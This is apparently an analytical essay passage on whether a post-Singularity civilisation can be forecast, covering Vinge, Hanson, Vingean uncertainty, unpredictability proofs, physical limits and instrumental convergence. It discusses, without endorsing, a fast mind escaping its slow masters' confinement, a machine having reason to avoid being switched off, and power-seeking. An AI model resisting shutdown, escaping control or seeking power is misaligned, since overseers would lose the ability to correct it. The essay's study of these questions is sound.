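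Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because a horizon depends on the observer, has many possible points of entry and keeps moving as one approaches. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since they had never tried to model how technology and society develop together. He expected a future with more and smarter machines to confuse them about as much as the present does. He also expected research organisations to build increasingly accurate models of the whole system, which might let people predict it better than anyone had before.

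Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon, but he thought the word "horizon" wrongly suggested that the same person would still be there to see it. He compared the change to a four-celled embryo growing into a child. Calling the child an enhanced embryo would understate the difference.

Machine forecasters might extend the horizon without changing people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison was indirect, since the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a more recent contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question,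 a margin far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

AI progress itself is harder for both human and machine forecasters to predict. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best of both have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then did so. The logarithmic penalty for that forecast is 3.0, against 0.69 for a forecast of 50 per cent. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

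Alexander also notes that, in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Most questions about life after the Singularity are conditional, so skill at ordinary forecasting is only weak evidence that machines can predict further past the Singularity than people can.

### Limits that need no superintelligence

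Some limits on forecasting have nothing to do with superhuman minds. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow roughly exponentially. If an error starts at size $\varepsilon$ and doubles every $d$ days, it reaches the largest tolerable size, $E$, after

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A superintelligence with far better instruments would face the same arithmetic. Chaos does leave many coarse questions open to prediction, however. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

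The philosopher Karl Popper described another limit in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. They therefore cannot predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. A person in 1900 who could have explained exactly how a transistor works would have come close to inventing it. Popper thought that no scientific predictor, including a calculating machine, could predict its own future results.

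Popper's argument rules out foreseeing the content of a discovery, but people can often predict that someone will find a cheaper or faster way to do something, as chip makers did for decades. The argument also applies only to predicting one's own discoveries. A more advanced civilisation that observed ours might predict our next inventions because it would already have made them.

Both limits apply before and after a Singularity. A civilisation that made discoveries faster would reach Popper's limit sooner, which could make forecasts less accurate even if its minds were easy to understand. Vinge's stronger claim depends on a difficulty that comes from the superhuman minds themselves, and Hanson repeatedly asked Leitl what that difficulty was. Leitl answered that gods are incomprehensible partly by definition, because a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a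 wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there are many possibilities between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. He also asked why anyone should believe that there will ever be gods, if being incomprehensible is part of the definition.

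## The argument from smarter minds to unpredictable behaviour

Vinge never set out his reasoning as a list of premises, but his essays and replies contain all the parts of one. It is easier to test in that form:

1. Human forecasts of what a society will do rest on models of human minds.
2. Superintelligences will have minds that differ from human minds in kind.
3. A lesser mind cannot model a greater one that differs from it in kind.
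4. Superintelligences will control the course of the civilisation.
5. Therefore, human forecasts of what that civilisation will do will fail.

The conclusion follows only if "model" means the same thing throughout the argument, but the word has at least two meanings. Modelling a mind can mean working out everything it will think and do, or it can mean knowing enough about it to make useful forecasts, as a shopkeeper does when expecting people to buy more umbrellas in the rain. Nobody can model even a neighbour in the first sense, let alone a superintelligence. The argument therefore works only if people cannot model a superintelligence in the second sense either.

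The premises also concern superintelligences, but a civilisation whose best machine is only slightly cleverer than its best engineer has already passed its Singularity. That machine may think much as the engineer does and control nothing. So even if the argument is sound, humans might still be able to predict the civilisation's behaviour for some time after the Singularity.

### Forecasts that leave out psychology

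Most social forecasts depend on psychology, even when the forecaster never mentions it. An economist who expects a higher price to reduce sales assumes that buyers would rather keep their money. Extrapolating a trend usually depends on psychology too. Von Foerster's population formula contained no psychology, and it went wrong when parents stopped wanting large families. A curve fitted to human behaviour is a guide to the future only while people keep behaving in the same way. If superintelligences take over the decisions, forecasters can no longer assume that past patterns of behaviour will continue.

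Some forecasts would still hold after the change. A civilisation cannot use more energy than it can collect, whatever its members are like, and Nielsen suggested in 1998 that forecasters could at least start by excluding what physical law forbids. Premise 1 is therefore true of most forecasts but not all, which rules out the most extreme conclusion, that people could know nothing. But excluding only the physically impossible leaves an enormous range of futures open.

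### Faster minds and different minds

Premise 2 depends on Vinge's distinction between weak superhumanity, which is a human-equivalent mind running faster, and strong superhumanity, which is a difference in kind. Vinge introduced the weak sort with a thought experiment about a person locked in their house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For every day that passes for the masters, the prisoner has about 2,700 years to plan an escape. Vinge used this to argue that nobody could confine such a mind for long. The masters could understand the escape plan if someone explained it to them, but they would never hear of it in time.

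Speed alone can therefore ruin a forecast. Suppose that historians and economists could forecast a human society reasonably well for 50 years. If the same society ran a million times faster, those 50 years would be over in 26 minutes, and a forecast for the following week would have to cover 19,000 years of its history. The forecasters would still understand the minds involved quite accurately, but that understanding would be almost useless for the forecast. This horizon is real, but it does not depend on premise 2.

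Vinge did not expect this situation to last. In 1998, he put sped-up uploads (human minds copied onto computers) in the weak category, because the people would not become "much greater within themselves". He had also written that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. A mind running at a million times human speed would live through a few thousand years in a day or two. If he was right about the tape loop, a weakly superhuman mind left to itself would soon become rather easy to predict.

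Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog that gains no human insight in a thousand years is persuasive because a dog lacks something that extra time does not supply. The example shows that some minds differ in kind, but premise 2 requires that people lack something comparable, and the example does not show this.

Most of what Vinge said about strongly superhuman minds concerns how they are organised. He thought that they could copy and merge parts of themselves, and that each would probably be a society of smaller minds, some of them very competent. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan replied that much of this already exists. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and he pointed out that a chief executive's decisions rest on more prior work than any one person could hold in mind. People forecast what companies will do, sometimes quite well, without following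 what everyone inside them is thinking. A mind could therefore be organised very differently from a human one and still be partly predictable. However, a company's parts are people, and most of the clues a forecaster uses come from their motives, such as wanting pay and disliking being shouted at.

Vinge also came to think it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a person. It would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by a vast amount of unconscious work. This might not help a forecaster much. If a mediocre chess player always makes the move that a computer recommends, her moves are as hard to predict as the computer's, even though her conscious reasoning is trivial to understand.

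### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge's favourite support for premise 3 was a comparison between Mark Twain and a goldfish. In a 1997 interview, which More reprints in part in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that if you brought Twain forward to that year, you could explain everything about how the world works to him in a day or two, but a goldfish would remain "permanently clueless". People facing ordinary technical progress are in Twain's position, but after the Singularity they would be in the goldfish's. Vinge used the goldfish again in a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, and said he was more inclined than most people to think nobody could see beyond the event horizon.

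Hanson objected to the idea that minds form a single ranking in which each is baffled by those above it. A goldfish does not understand people because it apparently cannot understand anything abstractly, including other goldfish. Humans have general language and can reason about things they have never encountered, which Hanson took to be a threshold that fish have not crossed. On this view, how well one mind grasps the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds.

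In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to the Extropians list, Hanson (1998) added that people can already use concepts from the sciences of mind to imagine "a zoo of possible minds" and work out when somebody would want to build each kind. He granted that people are slow and have unreliable memories, but thought that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important. He expected foresight to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities", as it does today.

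Sullivan supported him with an argument from the theory of computation. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a very simple universal machine can do any step-by-step calculation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper is such a machine. Sullivan found it odd to rely on this thesis to argue that computers can think, and then to suppose that a thinking computer does something beyond computation. When Leitl called it presumptuous to believe that nothing could top the "bipedal ape", Sullivan answered in *Re: The Singularity* that it was no more presumptuous than believing that no programming language will be more powerful than the ones we have. Existing languages can already express every computation, so on the usual view no language could be more powerful.

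Universality is of limited help to a forecaster, because a forecast must be finished before the event it predicts. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to about 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its work. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, proposed predicting Deep Blue's moves this way but admitted that it would take unfeasibly long. The person doing the calculation would also not learn from it why a move was good.

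Hanson's point about concepts is the better one, since a good concept can save the forecaster from doing the calculation. Anyone who knows that Deep Blue is playing to win knows something useful without examining any positions. But a threshold crossed in the past does not rule out another one ahead. Even if there is no higher level of what minds can compute, some ideas may be too large for any person to hold in mind at once.

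Vinge had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He admitted that his intuition to the contrary rested on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially analogies with distributed systems, in which many computers work together. He was more confident of the mild form of his claim. Hanson accepted that form and granted that higher technologies might allow styles of cognition radically different from ours.

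Another weakness is that the goldfish comparison is about following explanations, not making forecasts. Twain, Vinge's example of a mind that can follow the change, could have understood 1997 after a day or two of explanation, but he could not have predicted it in 1897. Conversely, a goldfish can learn that a shadow over the tank comes before food, much as Finney's butterfly can avoid people without understanding them.

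### Predicting the win without the moves

If you could predict every move that the chess computer Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance without a machine's help, but they did know that it would try to win. Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that as a program gets more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead.

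Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves in every position, and a forecaster with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5 per cent chance. The logarithmic penalty is then 3.0 for every move, and the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in $10^{52}$. But the forecaster can safely give Deep Blue a 99 per cent chance of beating an amateur, and the penalty when it wins is only 0.01.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the forecaster's own probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. The forecaster assigns the same probabilities to each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because the forecaster also knows that whatever Deep Blue plays will probably be good. The list of probabilities does not include this knowledge. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could work out the consequences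 of every move and would not need such indirect knowledge.

If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect to lose sooner, because the program has probably found an advantage that the opponent missed. The same move from RandomBlue should make the opponent expect to win sooner.

All this depends on knowing the program's goal. Suppose the forecaster does not know whether Deep Blue is playing ordinary chess or the variant in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. Deep Blue's skill makes one of two results nearly certain, but the forecaster can only give each a 50 per cent chance, for a penalty of 0.69. Making the program stronger would not improve that forecast. A superintelligence could have any of a huge number of goals, so someone who knew only that it would succeed would know very little about what it would do.

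A forecaster might try to infer an agent's goal from its past behaviour. Arbital suggests that if the agent's earlier actions had consequences that are easy to describe, producing such consequences may be its goal, and one can expect more of them. This inference is reasonable, but it can fail badly when the agent has been observed only for short periods. Somebody who had watched only the first ten moves of many chess games might conclude that the players aimed to bring out their knights and bishops and move their kings to safety.

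Chess is also unusually easy to forecast in other ways. The rules are fixed, only three results are possible, and nothing off the board changes. Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would beat an amateur, but they could not have predicted the moves or the winner if it had played an exact copy of itself. Noughts and crosses is so simple that people already know how to play it perfectly, so no player, however intelligent, could surprise them with a better move. Civilisations are much more like chess than noughts and crosses, but they have no agreed list of possible results. A forecaster who knew that a superintelligence would cure a certain disease would still not know what else it might do on the way.

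Vingean uncertainty is therefore a good counterexample to premise 3 as a general rule, since it involves a lesser mind usefully modelling a greater one. But it helps a forecaster predict a particular superintelligence only to the extent that the forecaster knows its goal.

### What the formal results prove

Several authors have tried to prove that minds are unpredictable. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers the most direct attempt. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof takes four steps:

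1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument depends heavily on the words "precisely and consistently". At most, the proof shows that no person can work out all of a superintelligence's decisions. It does not rule out predicting some of them, or where they lead. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that better-than-random prediction is still possible. His own examples are game-playing programs whose developers could not foresee the moves but expected the programs to try to win.

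Even the narrow result needs more conditions than he gives. If a superintelligence truthfully announced each decision a day in advance, anyone could predict its decisions without becoming any smarter. An engineer could do the same by running a second copy of the program on the same data and looking at the answer early. The proof works only if the person has to reach each decision by thinking about the problem unaided. With that condition added, the proof is correct, but it shows little more than that people cannot reason beyond their own ability.

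The same reasoning would show that an ordinary player cannot consistently predict a grandmaster's moves. That is true, but people can still forecast a society that contains grandmasters. The argument also needs to show that unpredictable decisions make a civilisation unpredictable, and Yampolskiy's proof does not show this.

Yampolskiy also cites two ideas from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But programmers rarely need to judge arbitrary programs, and they can prove a good deal about programs written with proof in mind. The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility means that, for some systems, the only way to learn a later state is to run every step. But Yampolskiy also reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found some irreducible systems become predictable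 when one ignores the small details. Both ideas also apply to programs with no intelligence, so they give no reason to think that intelligence makes a system hard to predict.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves a more relevant theorem about programs that predict a sequence one symbol at a time. The complexity of a sequence is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be very complex, even with unlimited data and computing power. This result comes closest to proving that a small mind cannot predict a large one.

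However, the paper proves that a predictor can learn some sequences vastly more complex than itself. For example, a sequence might consist of a million coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, followed by zeros for ever. Any program that generates it must contain nearly all the tosses, so the sequence is very complex. Yet the rule "always guess zero" makes about half a million mistakes and then no more. The theorem rules out a simple method that works on everything, but forecasters only need a method that works on one civilisation, for the questions they care about. The coin tosses also show that a sequence can be complex without being produced by anything intelligent.

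Prediction can fail even when neither side is smarter than the other. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) considers players who try to learn each other's behaviour by watching what they do. When one player acts on a prediction, the opponent notices and adjusts, which makes the prediction wrong. In some strategic situations this loop never settles, so perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other from their actions alone. People in conflict with a superintelligence might find it unpredictable for this reason too, but human opponents, such as generals and poker players, already have the same problem with each other.

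Yampolskiy also quotes an informal argument from Arbital that is stronger than any of these proofs. An agent that knows facts we do not know may win with strategies we could not have recognised beforehand. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the options available in the twentieth, although the people of both centuries were the same species, and it would be surprising if we were the first generation to know all the relevant laws of nature. This is a good reason to distrust any list of things a superintelligence might do, but a forecaster can still predict that it will achieve its goals.

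### A test from mathematics

In July 2026 an AI system helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The result allows a small test of whether people can understand an answer they could not find themselves. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point, and wherever the determinant is not zero, one can undo the map locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the whole map (Terence Tao, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026, on his blog What's new).

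The question had been open since 1939, according to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. With $u$ standing for $1+xy$, the map is:

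$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= u^3 z + u(3u+1)\,y^2\\
f_2 &= y + 3x\left[u^2 z + (3u+1)\,y^2\right]\\
f_3 &= x\left(2 - 3xy - x^2 z\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) sets out, it sends three different points to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$:

$$\left(0,\,0,\,-\tfrac14\right),\quad \left(1,\,-\tfrac32,\,\tfrac{13}{2}\right),\quad \left(-1,\,\tfrac32,\,\tfrac{13}{2}\right)$$

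The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three places. A reader can check the values with school algebra. At the second point, for example, $f_3 = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Computer-checked proofs appeared almost immediately.

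Mathematicians came to understand the counterexample nearly as fast. Gao records that another mathematician found an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and that David Speyer gave a geometric explanation on 23 July, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. In September, van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) how someone could have found one with very elementary mathematics and no AI. This supports Hanson's view, because a result that people had failed to find for 87 years turned out to be well within human understanding.

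Some of the understanding also came from AI. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) mentions an early geometric explanation that its author found using AI and posted the day after the counterexample. Gao discloses that Claude Fable 5 assisted with his proofs. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explained only part of the map. They used simple properties to explain which combinations of $x$, $y$ and $z$ appear in it, but could not explain the coefficients.

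We can learn much less from the case about goals and strategies. People had asked the question themselves and had agreed long before on what would count as an answer, so anyone could test the map without knowing how Claude Fable had found it. Goals have no comparable test, since a mind that says it wants to protect its makers cannot prove it by giving them three numbers to check. A strategy is also hard to check in advance, because whether it works depends on how everyone else responds, and its author may have reasons to hide it.

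The example is also favourable because the answer fits on three lines. Some true statements may have no short proof, and people could check a billion-page proof only by trusting another machine. Most importantly, the mathematicians understood the map after they had seen it, but nobody had predicted it. On this evidence, people are better able to explain a superior mind's work than to predict it, which is Twain's position again. Four days is a very short time in mathematics, but it might be too long if the result were an irreversible action.

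### Who is in control

Premise 4 does not follow from the existence of superintelligences. In 1998 Benford doubted that a small group that raced ahead could ignore everyone else, because he thought it would have to deal with the rest of humanity to get supplies and physical protection. Vinge replied that such beings would probably soon have infrastructure of their own. That seems likely in the long run, but while they depend on human suppliers and courts, forecasters can still predict part of the civilisation's course by ordinary methods.

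Nielsen questioned whether more intelligent beings would dominate humans, and compared the relationship to that between humans and bacteria. Vinge agreed that humans do not really dominate bacteria. He suggested that humans and superhumans might live in the same place, and that people might even mistake a superhuman mind for a force of nature. The superhumans might also prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. In that case, people could still use human models to predict their own society, but they would not see most of what the wider civilisation did.

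Control can also make the future easier to predict. A working thermostat makes the temperature of a house much easier to forecast, because it cancels out the weather. A single superintelligence in firm control might likewise cancel out many of the accidents that make human history hard to forecast. In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge recalled once suggesting that any goal humans could state, and whose success they could measure, might be attainable after the Singularity. He accepted Nielsen's examples of goals that would not be attainable. But to the extent that the suggestion is right, what happens depends less on luck and more on what the controlling minds want.

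So premise 4 supports the conclusion only when forecasters do not know those wants, or when several superintelligences with opposed goals share control. If the superintelligences are equally matched, knowing their goals is not enough to predict which of them will prevail.

### What an intelligence explosion adds

The argument does not assume that minds improve quickly, but an intelligence explosion would strengthen it by leaving people less time to learn how each generation of minds behaves. Someone who needs a year to understand one generation gains little if a new one arrives every month, unless the lessons carry over.

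The gap would also grow. Hanson's view that people can understand other minds through general concepts is most plausible for minds slightly better than ours, and an intelligence explosion might pass through that stage very quickly. A wider gap would make a superintelligence's moves harder to predict, but its success against human opposition easier to predict. If the explosion mainly produces more human-equivalent minds, they may not differ from ours in kind.

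The number of redesigns matters most, because prediction depends heavily on goals and each redesign could change them. Suppose the founders know the first machine's goal exactly, and each redesign has an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving it. The chance that the original goal remains is about 90 per cent after ten redesigns and about 37 per cent after a hundred. An intelligence explosion could fit those hundred redesigns into a few years, while a slow civilisation might take centuries over them and correct mistakes along the way.

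Each generation of designers would face a version of the problem that people face now. Arbital points out that an agent building a more intelligent successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do. It has to reason more abstractly, much as Deep Blue's programmers reasoned about Deep Blue. But it would have strong reasons to get this right, since a successor with a different goal would work towards that goal instead, and later generations might pursue it far more effectively. If the risk of losing the original goal began at 1 per cent and halved with every redesign, the total risk would never exceed about 2 per cent.

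The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts, and which one to adopt depends on how reliably superhuman designers can pass on their goals. As of December 2026, nobody has observed any such designers.

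## What might stay predictable

Nobody has observed a superhuman designer, so forecasts about one must start from something else people know. In the 1998 exchange, the Australian writer Damien Broderick suggested that history might offer no guidance after the Singularity, except perhaps "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics". Other writers have looked to the means most goals require and the goals founders give their machines. Any of these might support a forecast about a post-Singularity civilisation, where superintelligence sets the course, even if the forecaster cannot follow a superintelligence's thoughts.

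### Physical limits

Nielsen wanted forecasters to start with what physics rules out, and gave faster-than-light signalling as an example. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has seen this happen, and Nielsen thought it very likely that even a dominant AI could not do it. If so, a civilisation that starts to spread from one star in the year 3000 will control nothing beyond 1,000 light years from that star in the year 4000.

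Heat is another limit. Almost all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat, so if it uses energy at a steady rate, it has to get rid of heat at the same rate. If it caught all the Sun's light with a shell the size of Earth's orbit, the outside of the shell would settle at about 120 °C. A larger shell would be cooler but would give off just as much heat in total.

Computers face a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of a memory, 0 and 1, into a single state. The disorder that this removes from the memory has to reappear somewhere else, usually as heat. The least energy this takes is

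$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, the cost is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules a bit. A civilisation that used the Sun's entire output at that temperature could erase at most about $10^{47}$ bits a second.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit does not cap the amount of computation, because computers do not have to erase their intermediate results. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes a computer that stores every intermediate result, writes down the answer and then reverses its steps to return to its starting state. In principle, it uses energy only to set up the inputs and record the output. It will still make occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

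Sandberg and his co-authors used Landauer's formula to predict behaviour. As the universe expands, its background radiation will cool from about 3 kelvins today to about $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvins in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough to erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can today. They suggested that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible would gather its materials and lie dormant until the universe cools. They called this *aestivation*, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

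Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, used the same physics to reach the opposite conclusion. They argued that a civilisation would have a reason to wait for the universe to cool only after it had taken control of all the matter within reach and used it up. The disorder from erased bits does not have to go into the background radiation, because an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can drive the eraser, and the cold body can absorb the disorder. The number of bits a civilisation can erase this way depends on how far its matter is from equilibrium, and waiting does not increase it. They also found that the cooling sky gives a civilisation an additional reason to take control of matter, even if that matter is otherwise useless.

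Both papers accept Landauer's limit, but one predicts that civilisations will sleep and the other that they will stay active. A physical limit restricts a civilisation's options, but its choice among them also depends on its aims and on which ways round the limit it finds. Our knowledge of physics may also be incomplete, although a new theory would have to agree with every experiment that supports the present one.

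### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Some of Nielsen's limits are theorems. In 1982 two groups of physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device could copy two different states, turning $A$ into $AA$ and $B$ into $BB$. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the device would turn the combined state $A + B$ into $AA + BB$. But two copies of $A + B$ would be

$$(A+B)(A+B) = AA + AB + BA + BB$$

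which is a different state, so the device fails. The proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people can learn a good deal about the limits of future technology without knowing what the technology will be.

Nielsen also mentioned a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The task is to work out the output of a logic circuit from a description far shorter than the circuit itself. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method handles every case. Nielsen said this was also true of quantum computers, but the standard proof covers only deterministic computers. A superintelligence could still solve small cases, or large ones that happen to be easy.

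Most of the limits that computer scientists rely on are conjectures. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and is met if at least one of the three has the value named. The task is to find out whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ greater than zero. Researchers have used it to show that many other problems must be hard too, such as finding a group of $k$ people in a large network who all know one another.

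In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an AI-generated proof. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with his fellow computer scientist Bill Gasarch, explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new method's running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis that one of the company's internal models discovered. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than $n$, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c > 0$.

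Computer scientists had believed such conjectures mainly because nobody had refuted them. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a draft he had written two years earlier about two similar conjectures, one on finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the other on finding the shortest routes through a network. His first reason for believing them was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, which he admitted was "not mathematical evidence". Both conjectures were also disproved in October 2026. Fortnow had written in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely sure of assumptions like these, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future, a prediction that held for ten years.

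Conjectured limits are a poor basis for predictions past a Singularity, because they rest on people's long record of failing to solve a problem. That record shows the problem is hard for people, but the Singularity introduces minds that are better at solving problems.

The refutation has made almost no practical difference so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. No computer could hold an input large enough to benefit. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour, and that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true,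 although the hypothesis no longer supports them.

AI has also turned a suspected limit into a proven one. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that an arithmetic circuit needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices. For matrices with a million rows and columns, that is about 16 trillion operations. Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove the exponent optimal. He adds that nobody has proved the limit for Boolean circuits, which work on single bits. Superhuman mathematicians might therefore make some forecasts more certain, though each theorem applies only to the kind of machine it describes.

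The largest question of this kind, P versus NP, remains open. It asks, roughly, whether every puzzle whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he has "given up predicting what AI will prove next", but he still predicts that AI will not settle P versus NP on its own.

### Means that most goals require

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it, listing means such as survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A machine whose only aim is to fetch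 coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

In a simple example, an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, and the right leads to a room where the agent can pick any of three others. If the agent ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite will be behind the right door three times out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021. They defined a situation's power as its average value across a wide range of goals, and showed that the best plans for randomly chosen goals tend to lead to situations with high power. Being switched off is like taking the left door, because it leaves the agent with only one outcome.

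The right door has an advantage because the agent can choose among the three outcomes behind it. If the agent were given one of the three at random, and the values it placed on outcomes were also random, going left would be just as good on average.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines the thesis with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks whether she would choose some kinds of action more often than chance, that is, more than one time in $n$ when she has $n$ options. He finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, keep her present desires and favour actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

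A simple example reproduces the bias against chance. Suppose Sia has three options, two with certain outcomes and one that is a coin toss between two other outcomes, and she assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. She will choose the coin toss about 29 per cent of the time instead of 33, because the average of two random values is less likely to be very high than a single random value.

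Gallow's biases are weak, and they can conflict. A plan to gain power usually opens up more choices but also leaves more to chance. When a reader asked about such a plan, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

Gallow also objects to a step in Bostrom's reasoning. Bostrom argues that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow replies that a billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to earn it, because he values the time more. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop on the way and develop advanced technology.

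In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent will not necessarily do something just because it would serve some of its goals. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To predict that machines will permanently disempower humanity, one has to show that they would pursue power to an extreme degree, however much this harmed people. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments, including Turner's theorem, do not show this. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts of this do not support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

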